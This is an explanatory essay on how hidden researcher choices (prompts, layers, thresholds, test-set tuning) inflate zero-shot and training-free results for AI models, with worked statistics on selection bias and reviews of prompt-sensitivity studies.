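# Hidden degrees of freedom in zero-shot and training-free claims about AI models

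## Zero-shot and training-free claims, and the choices behind them

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that users normally don't change. To have the model sort film reviews or translate a sentence, a user types an instruction, called the prompt. Researchers call a result zero-shot when they gave the model no labelled examples of the task (items paired with their correct answers). They call it few-shot when the prompt contains a handful of such examples. A method is training-free when it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

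The terms "zero-shot" and "training-free" describe what happened to the model but leave out the researcher's choices. The researcher wrote a prompt, picked a model and settled perhaps ten other matters, often after comparing how the alternatives scored on labelled data. A zero-shot score can therefore depend a good deal on labels that the model was never given.

Before chatbots, zero-shot learning in image recognition meant identifying kinds of object that were missing from the training pictures, using side information such as a list of each animal's attributes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) reviewed that field in *Zero-Shot Learning* and found some published results flawed. They wrote that tuning a method's settings on the test classes "violates the zero-shot assumption".

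For language models, the usage of "zero-shot" follows *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested the model, without changing its weights, on prompts with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. In a footnote, they warned that people had also used "zero-shot" to mean that no weights changed, even when the prompt contained many examples.

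Elicitation means searching for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. A researcher who reports an elicited result openly presents this search as part of the work.

### A detector of false statements

Suppose a researcher wants to detect false statements by looking inside a model, without training anything. The model, invented for this example, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 32 layers, or successive steps of computation. For each token, each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on a real truthfulness detector, reports that this list has 3,584 numbers in Qwen-2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model.

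The researcher feeds the words "true" and "false" into the model and, at some layer, subtracts the activation for "true" from the activation for "false". The result is a direction that might represent falsehood. The researcher then puts each test statement into a prompt and scores it by taking the dot product of the activation at the last token with this direction. A high score suggests that the statement is false, and any statement that scores above a decision threshold counts as false.

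Unlike accuracy (the share of correct verdicts), AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly drawn false statement scores higher than a randomly drawn true one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

Two other techniques work on activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from them. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the simplest form, σ(w·u), where u is the activation at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of weights, and σ maps the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. The language model stays frozen, but w is learned from labelled examples, so people who work on detectors often reserve "training-free" for methods that fit no classifier either. Steering changes the activations by adding a vector, multiplied by a strength, while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way. *Understanding Unreliability of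 Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that most methods derive the vector from pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its absence or opposite.

A configuration is one complete set of choices. With 5 candidate prompts, 32 layers and 10 possible cut-offs, the detector has 5 × 32 × 10 = 1,600 configurations. Reporting AUROC removes the choice of cut-off and leaves 160.

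### The choices, in the order they arise

The researcher first picks a model version. Providers may change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks for the dated identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview rather than just "GPT-4". The researcher then chooses the prompt template, which is the fixed wording around each item, and the answer words. Where a dataset labelled its items 0 and 1, Brown and colleagues let GPT-3 choose between more meaningful words such as "True" and "False". If the model has to write an answer, someone also sets the decoding rule, which turns the model's word-by-word probabilities into text and includes how much randomness to allow.

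The hypothetical detector generates no text, so it has no decoding settings to choose, but it does require a choice of layer, and many layers are defensible. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes on three open models and found the best layers between 13 and 18 of 32 in two of them, but between 19 and 25 of 28 in the third. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that the best layer was always somewhere in the middle, but its depth varied with the model and the dataset.

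The token position matters too. Detectors commonly use the last token, though Wang and colleagues got better detection from the end of the first generated sentence. Earlier researchers had got their best results from the token that holds the exact answer, but finding that token requires the correct answer, which a detector isn't supposed to need.

Some methods then need a strength or a mixing weight. In steering, researchers typically choose the layer and strength by manual sweeps, according to *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026). One such sweep, in *Painless Activation Steering* (2025), covered 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32 for 15 behaviours and three models, using a separate validation split. In *Project and Mix*, Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026) present a training-free image classifier that uses two mixing weights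 to combine evidence from class names with evidence from a few example pictures. They try ten values for each weight, or 100 combinations, and keep the pair that does best on labelled validation data. They describe this as standard practice, which it does seem to be in their field.

The threshold is harder to set than it looks. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes TruthV, a real detector similar to the invented one. It uses small components inside the model whose activity rises, or for some components falls, when an answer is true. Within a single question, the best component ranked the true answer above the false one quite consistently. But across many questions, the scores for true and false answers overlapped heavily because each question had its own range, so a cut-off that works for one batch of statements may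 work badly for the next.

Choices about scoring and reporting can also change the results. If the model writes its answers, the researcher needs a rule for classifying replies such as "probably false, though it depends", and for whether to count a refusal as an error, treat it as missing or ask again. The researcher also chooses the metric and exactly how to compute it. Brown and colleagues usually scored a multiple-choice option by its probability per token. On three datasets they instead divided the option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", because that gave better results on the development set, a labelled set kept for such decisions. Finally, the researcher chooses which datasets to include in the paper, and can test a detector on six sets of statements but report only the four where it worked.

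### Where the worry comes from

In psychology, a researcher degree of freedom is a choice that affects a study's result and could defensibly have been made differently. The term comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which reports an experiment on 20 undergraduates. They heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After a statistical adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. The researchers reached this absurd conclusion with real students and real statistics, by using the freedom that any experimenter has.

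They then simulated experiments with no real effect, where the usual test should give a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% when the simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average. It was 7.7% when the researcher could add participants after a first look, 11.7% when they could adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. With all four options available, it was 60.7%. The options did not have to be improper. In about 30 published articles on reaction times, they found "too fast" defined as anything from under 100 to under 300 milliseconds, and saw nothing necessarily wrong with any of the definitions.

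*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argued that analysis choices can raise the chance of a false positive even when nobody searches for the best result. A test on data y with analysis choices φ can be written T(y; φ). Researchers are safe from this problem if they fix φ in advance, and they are fishing if they run every version and report the best. Gelman and Loken thought most researchers did neither. They ran a single analysis, T(y; φ(y)), whose form depended on the data, so other data would have led them to a different analysis. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) restates their point that the analyses other data would have prompted count as additional tests and so make a false positive more likely.

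The detector's author could do this without noticing. Suppose the first run, at layer 17, scores poorly, and the errors suggest that the prompt makes the model mishandle negated sentences. The author switches to another prompt, gets a better score and reports it. The author made only two runs and had a good reason for the change, but the errors on a different set of statements would have suggested a different change, with an equally good reason. Gelman and Loken came to regret the term "fishing", and even "researcher degrees of freedom", because people who know they did not search tend to conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them. They also allowed that choosing an analysis in response to the data would not be a huge problem where real differences and samples are large and measurement is precise.

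In psychology, the need to recruit and pay participants somewhat limits how many variations of a study researchers can try. Vaccaro points out that trying another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and that the abandoned configurations don't appear in the published paper. Vaccaro proposes preregistration, a public, dated commitment to a study's design and analysis before its data exist. Vaccaro considers ordinary machine-learning benchmarks less exposed to this problem because they come with fixed test sets and standard metrics. These protect a training-free detector less, because its author can still run all 1,600 configurations on the fixed test set.

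### What the researcher was allowed to look at

How much a choice can distort a score depends on the data used to make that choice. Researchers choose a configuration based on its scores on the selection data, and they compute the reported score on the evaluation data, or test set. The two may consist of the same items, and the term "zero-shot" alone doesn't show whether they do.

The strictest approach uses no task data and sets every choice by a fixed rule. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows a rule from earlier work and intervenes one layer past the middle of every model, which is layer 17 in a 32-layer model.

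A slightly looser setting allows the use of test inputs without their labels. Xian and colleagues call the image-recognition version transductive. In this setting, the detector's author could set the cut-off at the median score of the test statements. That needs no labels, but it assumes that half of the statements are false, which the author may know only from having built the dataset.

Methods described as zero-shot can also use labels from other tasks. TruthV selects its components with 30 labelled questions per dataset. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has no training set, so the 30 come from a science quiz, and Liu and colleagues call this a zero-shot case. That description is fair as long as the reader knows about the quiz. Settings chosen on one task can also work poorly on another. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*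 (2026) reports that the best settings differ even between small tasks drawn from one dataset.

A configuration is validation-tuned when it is chosen using labels from the same task, on items outside the test set. Most of TruthV's results are validation-tuned, since the 30 questions usually come from the dataset's own training portion. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object to calling a result few-shot when a large labelled set was used to choose the prompt. They reserve the term "true few-shot" for work in which the few given examples are the only labelled data used, both for learning and for choosing settings.

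In the most extreme case, the researcher uses the test labels to choose the configuration, which is then called test-tuned. This can be legitimate, since the setting that scores best on the test set, the oracle setting, is a useful upper bound when the paper presents it as one. Test-tuning can also be easy to miss. *CARPRT* (2026), a method for zero-shot image classification, notes that only test data are available for this task, and then supports its value for one parameter by showing that accuracy, which can't be computed without labels, peaks there across a range of datasets.

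### Three effects in one score

Suppose the test set has 200 statements, half of them false, and the detector's author reports an accuracy of 78%. The figures below are invented and leave out the few percentage points of random variation expected with a test set this size.

| How the author chose the configuration | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy on fresh statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By rule: layer 17, plainest prompt, cut-off at zero | 68% | 68% |
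| Best of 1,600 on 500 separate labelled statements | 74% | 74% |
| Best of 1,600 on the test set | 78% | 74% |

The drop from 78% to 74% in the last row is selection optimism. Some of the 1,600 configurations happen to suit these 200 statements, and the search selects them, but this chance advantage does not carry over to new statements. This optimism tends to grow with the number of configurations and shrink as the test set gets larger. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures a closely related quantity, the test-tuned configuration's score minus the validation-tuned one's, both on the test set. Here that difference is also 4 points. It can never be negative, because the test-tuned configuration is by definition the best on that set.

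The 6 points between 68% and 74%, by contrast, are a real improvement that comes from using labels and holds up on fresh statements. The objection is to describing the result as zero-shot. A user with no labelled statements, for whom zero-shot methods are intended, will get 68%. A user with 500 can get 74%, but could also use them to train a probe. Perez and colleagues argue that a method tuned on labelled data should be compared with ordinary supervised learning that uses the same total amount. The standard advice is to set aside separate data for selection, which removes the optimism from the reported score but not the gain from labels.

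The remaining effect comes from the comparison with a baseline, so it doesn't show in the detector's own score. Suppose the baseline is to ask the model directly whether each statement is true, and this scores 71% with a single prompt copied from an earlier paper. The detector then appears to be 7 points better. If the author had searched as hard for the baseline's prompt, answer words and cut-off, also on the test set, the baseline might have reached 77%, leaving a lead of one point. The problem remains even if every choice is made on the 500 separate statements. The detector then scores 74% and still beats the untuned baseline's 71%, but the baseline might score 73% if it were tuned on those statements too.

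Fregonara and colleagues call it unfair to compare a method tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data. They also cite a case where the only imbalance was in tuning effort. When researchers tuned three ordinary training settings of a plain baseline on validation data, the baseline outperformed several specialised methods.

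## How choosing the best score inflates it: the statistics

A score on a finite test set is partly luck. A configuration that would classify 70% of an endless supply of statements correctly may score 67% or 74% on the researcher's 200. Its measured score is its true accuracy plus an error. Over many possible test sets, this error averages zero for a configuration fixed beforehand, but more than zero for whichever configuration scores highest, because a positive error helps a configuration reach the top.

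### The luckiest of K

Suppose K configurations all have the same true accuracy μ, and their errors are independent and roughly normal with standard deviation σ. The best score belongs to the configuration with the largest error, so its expected value is

μ + σ × m(K),

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the same expression for an auction in which everyone bids their own estimate of what an item is worth. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated most, which economists call the winner's curse. The factor m(K) is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.54 for 10, 2.07 for 32, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It never exceeds √(2 ln K), so it grows very slowly once K is large.

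With 200 items and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. If a researcher tries 32 equally good configurations with independent errors, the best score should be about 2.07 standard errors above 70%, or 77%. On new items, that configuration's score would fall back to about 70%.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on language model leaderboards, notes that among equally good models, luck raises the scores near the top and lowers those near the bottom. A researcher who plotted the 32 configurations would see accuracies from about 63% to 77% and could easily conclude that the choice of configuration matters a great deal.

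This inflation doesn't require training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that picking the prompt that agrees best with a set of labels favours prompts that suited that particular sample, even though the model learned nothing from it.

### Errors that the configurations share

In practice, researchers usually test all the configurations on the same 200 items. If the sample contains many easy statements, all the scores rise together without changing which configuration wins. Choosing the best score inflates it only through the part of the error that differs between configurations.

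If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, this separate part has standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), and the inflation becomes σ√(1 − ρ) × m(K). At a correlation of 0.8, the 7 points in the example shrink to 3.2 × 0.447 × 2.07, or about 3. The table applies this formula to other cases, again with a true accuracy of 70%. Each cell gives the inflation in percentage points, first for independent errors and then for errors with a correlation of 0.8.

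| Test items | Best of 10 | Best of 32 | Best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10.0 / 4.5 | 13.4 / 6.0 | 16.3 / 7.3 |
| 200 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 6.7 / 3.0 | 8.1 / 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 1.3 | 3.6 / 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.3 / 0.6 | 1.6 / 0.7 |

Halving the inflation takes four times as many test items, while going from 10 configurations to 100 raises the inflation by only about 60%. The size of the test set therefore tends to matter more than the exact number of configurations. This is convenient because papers report the test set's size but often omit how many configurations were tried.

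Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on a real model with 7 billion weights. Their eight configurations combined two decoding settings, prompts with no examples or five, and the presence or absence of step-by-step reasoning. They ran all eight on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and treated the accuracies as the true ones. They then drew 20,000 tests of 64 questions each from these questions. On average, the best score was 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. The configuration with that score was 0.4 points worse than the best one, so luck added about 3.5 points to its score. On three other benchmarks, the best score was between 1.1 and 1.8 points too high.

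When they instead gave each configuration its own eight questions, the excess on MMLU-Pro was 18.9 points. Part of that increase comes from scoring each configuration on so few questions, and part from the configurations no longer sharing errors. They also found that calculations that assume normally distributed errors tend to overstate the inflation for small tests, especially when accuracies are near 100%, so the values in the table's 50-item row are probably somewhat high.

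The paper also gives an upper bound on the inflation that doesn't assume normal errors. As long as no two configurations have negatively correlated errors, the inflation cannot exceed (K − 1)/K × √V, where V is the sum of the variances of the K scores. Anyone with the item-level results can compute the bound, but it is loose. In the MMLU-Pro case it was 14.9 points, while the actual inflation was 3.1.

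### When some configurations really are better

The eight configurations differed in true accuracy, which reduced the inflation because a lucky error is unlikely to lift a configuration that is far behind to the top score. If their true accuracies had been equal and the errors unchanged, the best score would have been 5.2 points too high instead of 3.1.

To see how this works, suppose that true accuracies vary between configurations with standard deviation τ, and write s for the standard deviation of the separate part of the error. The measured scores then have standard deviation √(s² + τ²), and the best of K should read m(K) × √(s² + τ²) above the average configuration. The share of this lead that is real is

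λ = τ² / (s² + τ²),

which *Decision System Engineering* calls the reliability of the scores. The rest, 1 − λ, is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best.

For 32 configurations, 200 items and a correlation of 0.8, s is 1.45 points, and the formula gives the following.

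| True spread between configurations (τ) | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 points | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 points | 6.9 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 points | 12.8 | 12.1 | 0.7 |

The real part is the gain from labels. As the true spread increases, selection optimism shrinks but the gain from labels grows faster, so a zero-shot score can be more misleading even though less of it is due to luck. In the bottom row, a user with no labels and no way to tell the configurations apart would score about 12 points below the winner on fresh data.

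The inflation from choosing the best score shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than *The Optimizer's Curse* first reported. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler simulated a choice between three options for that paper and corrected the results a year later. The correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the expected disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, at 0.85 standard deviations of the noise when the three options are equal. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. It drops to 0.07 only at a separation of three standard deviations, where the decision-maker picks the right option 98% of the time.

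### The paired measure

Researchers don't know the true accuracies with real data, so they estimate the inflation from the gap that Fregonara and colleagues measure, which is the test-tuned configuration's test score minus the validation-tuned configuration's test score. The gap can't be negative, and it is zero when both sets favour the same configuration or favour different ones with equal test scores. Zero gaps should be common when one configuration is far ahead of the others or when there are few configurations to choose from.

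The gap can't be negative, so its average over many random splits will almost always be positive, and the size of that average matters more than its sign. If the validation and test sets are equally large and come from the same source, both rules choose equally good configurations on average, and the average gap equals the selection optimism. With a smaller validation set, the validation-tuned choice tends to be worse, which makes the gap larger than the optimism. Both rules use labels, so the gap doesn't measure the gain from having them. Even if the gap is zero, the result may be one that no zero-shot user could reproduce.

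### Selection can also go wrong on validation data

Choosing a configuration on separate data keeps the reported test score unbiased, but validation scores also partly reflect luck, and a researcher who trusts them too much can end up with a worse configuration. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this with small classifiers in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They tuned the settings by cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts, training on all but one, scoring on the one left out, and averaging over the parts. On 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose.

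Another experiment compared a classifier with one scale setting for all its inputs to a more flexible version with a separate setting for each input. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. But it had a significantly higher test error on most of 13 benchmarks. On the "heart" benchmark, its error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version, even though it had done better on the criterion used for tuning.

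Cawley and Talbot then examined a shortcut in which researchers tune the settings once on all the data before estimating performance by cross-validation with those settings fixed. The estimated error was too low on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with only two settings to tune. This bias was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

Treating every method alike did not reliably cancel the bias either. Another common shortcut was to tune on the first five splits of a benchmark and reuse the median settings for the rest. On 5 of the 13 benchmarks, this inflated one classifier's score significantly more than another's. Scores rose most where tuning was least reliable, because taking the median hid the bad settings.

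### What AUROC removes

Reporting AUROC removes the choices of cut-off and of how to scale the detector's scores, since it depends only on their order. Researchers can still choose the layer, the prompt and the token position. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) computed the paired gap for the choice of layer in models of brain-wave recordings. They mostly used AUROC and still found an average gap of 0.034.

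An author can also choose the sign of the score after seeing the results. If false statements tend to get lower scores, giving an AUROC of 0.45, the author may flip the sign and report 0.55. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard error of about 0.04 around 0.5. Flipping the sign whenever the result is below 0.5 raises the expected AUROC from 0.5 to 0.53. If the author can also pick the best of 32 useless layers, and their errors are independent, the expected AUROC is about 0.60. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers are far from independent.

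Many detectors eventually need a fixed cut-off, and developers often want one that rarely raises false alarms, meaning true statements flagged as false. If the target is a false-alarm rate of 1% and the developer has 100 true statements, the cut-off is set at the highest score among them, so a single statement determines it. On new true statements the false-alarm rate would average about 1%, but the middle 95% of such cut-offs would have rates from 0.03% to 3.6%. With 1,000 true statements, ten score at or above the cut-off, and the range narrows to 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000, it is 0.8% to 1.2%.

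Choosing a configuration by the share of false statements it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate is risky. With 100 true statements, the search favours any configuration in which the most suspicious-looking true statement happened to score low.

### The same arithmetic in significance tests

Some papers rest their claim on a significance test, such as a test of whether the detector beats its baseline. Flexible choices then make false positives more likely. If there is no real effect, k independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 40% for ten tests.

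Extra choices still raise the false-positive rate when the tests overlap. In the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, the rate was 14.4% when researchers could choose between outcome measures and add participants. The option of adjusting for gender raised it to 30.9%, and a fourth option raised it to 60.7%. With all four options, a stricter significance level of 1% still left the rate at 21.5%.

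Crossing all the options would give 72 different analyses. They use much the same data, so their results are correlated. The false-positive rate of 60.7% is what about 18 independent tests would produce. Correlation weakens the effect here, as it does for configurations that share test items, but much of the effect remains.

Deciding when to stop collecting data can produce many false positives by itself. In a further simulation, the researcher began with 10 participants per condition, tested again after each additional one, and stopped when the result was significant or the count reached 50. That gave a false positive 22% of the time. An author who keeps adding test statements until the detector significantly beats the baseline is doing the same thing.

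### Searches that react to earlier scores

The formulas above assume that the researcher fixed the list of configurations before seeing any scores, but few searches work that way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies the adaptive case, where each step may depend on earlier results.

One of their arguments is based on counting bits. If everything the researcher has learned from the test set fits in b bits, the researcher could have seen at most 2^b different results, and so could try at most 2^b different configurations next. The search then carries no more risk of an inflated score than picking from 2^b configurations fixed in advance. But 2^b grows quickly, and 20 yes-or-no answers already allow about a million possibilities.

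*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant in a machine-learning competition could exploit this. The contestant submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 200 true-or-false items and 1,600 random lists, the best single list should score about 62% and the vote about 94%, though both have a true accuracy of 50%. In general, the inflation from k adaptive submissions on n items can grow like √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for k submissions fixed in advance.

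Both papers propose to limit what the researcher learns. Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the researcher and the test set. The researcher submits a quantity computed on the training data, such as a model's accuracy. If the value on the test set is close, the algorithm confirms only that. Otherwise, it returns the test-set value with random noise added. Dwork and colleagues proved that the answers stay accurate even when the number of submitted quantities is exponential in n, as long as the researcher overfits no more than about n² times.

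Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a simpler method, shows a new score on the leaderboard only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With k submissions and n test items, the error of the displayed best score stays within the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever the contestant does. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance, so no scoring method can fully remove the luck in picking the best of k submissions. The Ladder also weakens if one contestant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

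These are worst-case results, and most researchers aren't trying to attack their own test set. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest through the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had little overfitting. They suggest that people effectively follow the Ladder's rule when they use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best. Sweeping 32 layers and reporting the highest score, however small its lead, breaks that rule.

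## Experiments that vary prompts, decoding and scoring

Researchers have to run many configurations to find out how much they differ, and therefore how far the choice among them can distort a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, a well-documented human bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. For example, people who first consider whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres tend to guess a greater length than people who first consider whether it is longer than 500.

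Vaccaro crossed nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with five estimation questions, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, three system prompt conditions and two rules for outliers. The system prompt, an instruction that precedes the question, gave the model a human-like persona, offered it an incentive, or was absent. For each combination, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is 0 when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. Studies of people typically find values of 0.3 to 0.6, but the models' values ranged from below 0 to above 1.

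A researcher who reported only some of these results could have concluded that language models anchor much as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. Vaccaro points out that the researcher could even present three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring. Readers would take this for a robustness check, although the researcher had picked the three from a larger set.

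The range is wide partly because the design varies the model and the question, which ought to affect the results. Some models may anchor more strongly than others, and some questions may produce more anchoring. Each pairing of a model and a question accounts for only 54 of the combinations, and the overall range doesn't show how much the results vary within those 54.

Vaccaro's plot is a specification curve, a method from psychology. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, proposed it. The researcher runs every defensible version of an analysis and plots the results in order of size, so readers can see where any single result falls. Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, similarly reports the results from all reasonable ways of preparing the data.

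### Formats and wordings that should not matter

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the model, task and worked examples fixed and changed only the prompt's layout, such as the capitals in a label like "Answer", the punctuation after it, and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

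If the ten scores are roughly normal, a gap of 7.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.4. With 1,000 test items and errors correlated at 0.8, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2 points, so most of the typical gap was not due to chance. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

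Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instruction instead. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, most with well over 100 manually checked paraphrases. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. They scored each paraphrase on only 100 items, so some of the changes in ranking must have been noise. Still, the wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases. They recommended testing with many prompts and choosing a summary score to suit the purpose. The average over prompts shows how robust a model is, while the score with the best prompt matters more to a developer building a product with the model.

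### How much of this comes from rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. Benchmarks often compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, or search its reply for an answer in a fixed format. If the scoring program looks for "B" and the model correctly answers "the second option", the program marks it wrong. Some templates lead to such replies more often than others, so scores vary between templates even when the model knows the answer each time.

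To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the replies with a judge, a second language model that is given the question and the correct answer and decides whether the reply matches. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. They also measured how well the templates agreed on the ranking of four open models, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlation rose from 0.30 under probability scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

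Other checks supported this finding. Rankings on a mathematics benchmark were equally stable with the judge and with the benchmark's ordinary scoring program, which already recognises equivalent expressions. A different judge model gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, and the judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators.

With the judge, the four open models' scores on ARC-Challenge had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points across templates. The best of 12 templates should then score only about 0.7 to 1.7 points above the average template, which limits how much selective reporting can gain from a search over prompts.

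The argument probably explains part of the older findings. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared option probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for many tasks. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models, so their results don't show how much of the earlier gaps a judge would have removed. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they also changed both the scoring method and the type of output, since the judge scored written answers and the ordinary method used only the model's probabilities.

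Their results are weaker on harder questions. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, using the judge raised the ranking correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark. Its answers under the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. An average can stay steady while many individual answers change, because the gains and losses cancel.

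Using a judge also adds choices, such as Hua and colleagues' instruction to theirs to ignore all explanation for GPQA. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how much such judges depend on their prompts. A judge also can't help with a method that generates no text, such as the hypothetical lie detector.

### Newer models

Much of the evidence researchers still cite is old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls prompt sensitivity well documented and cites, among other results, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They changed the prompts without changing the correct answers and compared the results with those on the unchanged benchmark. The table shows the drop in points under the worst change of each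 type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrased question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

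The first column matters to anyone who deploys a model, because users make typing errors. It is less relevant to researcher degrees of freedom, since few researchers would defend a misspelled prompt. Paraphrasing is closer to a choice they face. Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points when prompts were paraphrased, which fits the view of Hua and colleagues. GPT-5 is the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so the figure may not hold at its usual settings. Even small changes can reorder models of similar ability, and a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

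Changing the prompt doesn't always have a measurable effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models answered 97% to 99% of questions from the US law school admission test correctly with no added prompt, with an expert persona, and with a constrained answer format. On 1,037 questions, none of the eight models tested showed a significant difference between the three conditions. For the leading models, an equivalence test confirmed that any difference was small enough to ignore. The test was inconclusive for small models, whose results varied more. A model that is right 98% of the time has almost no room to improve with a better prompt, so this result may not carry over to harder tests.

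These choices have more room to affect results when questions have no correct answer. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that gave eight models 18 value dilemmas. Switching only the prompt language to English moved the measured preferences by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six choices. The models' order on one of the measures stayed much the same, so the comparison between models was more stable than any one model's profile.

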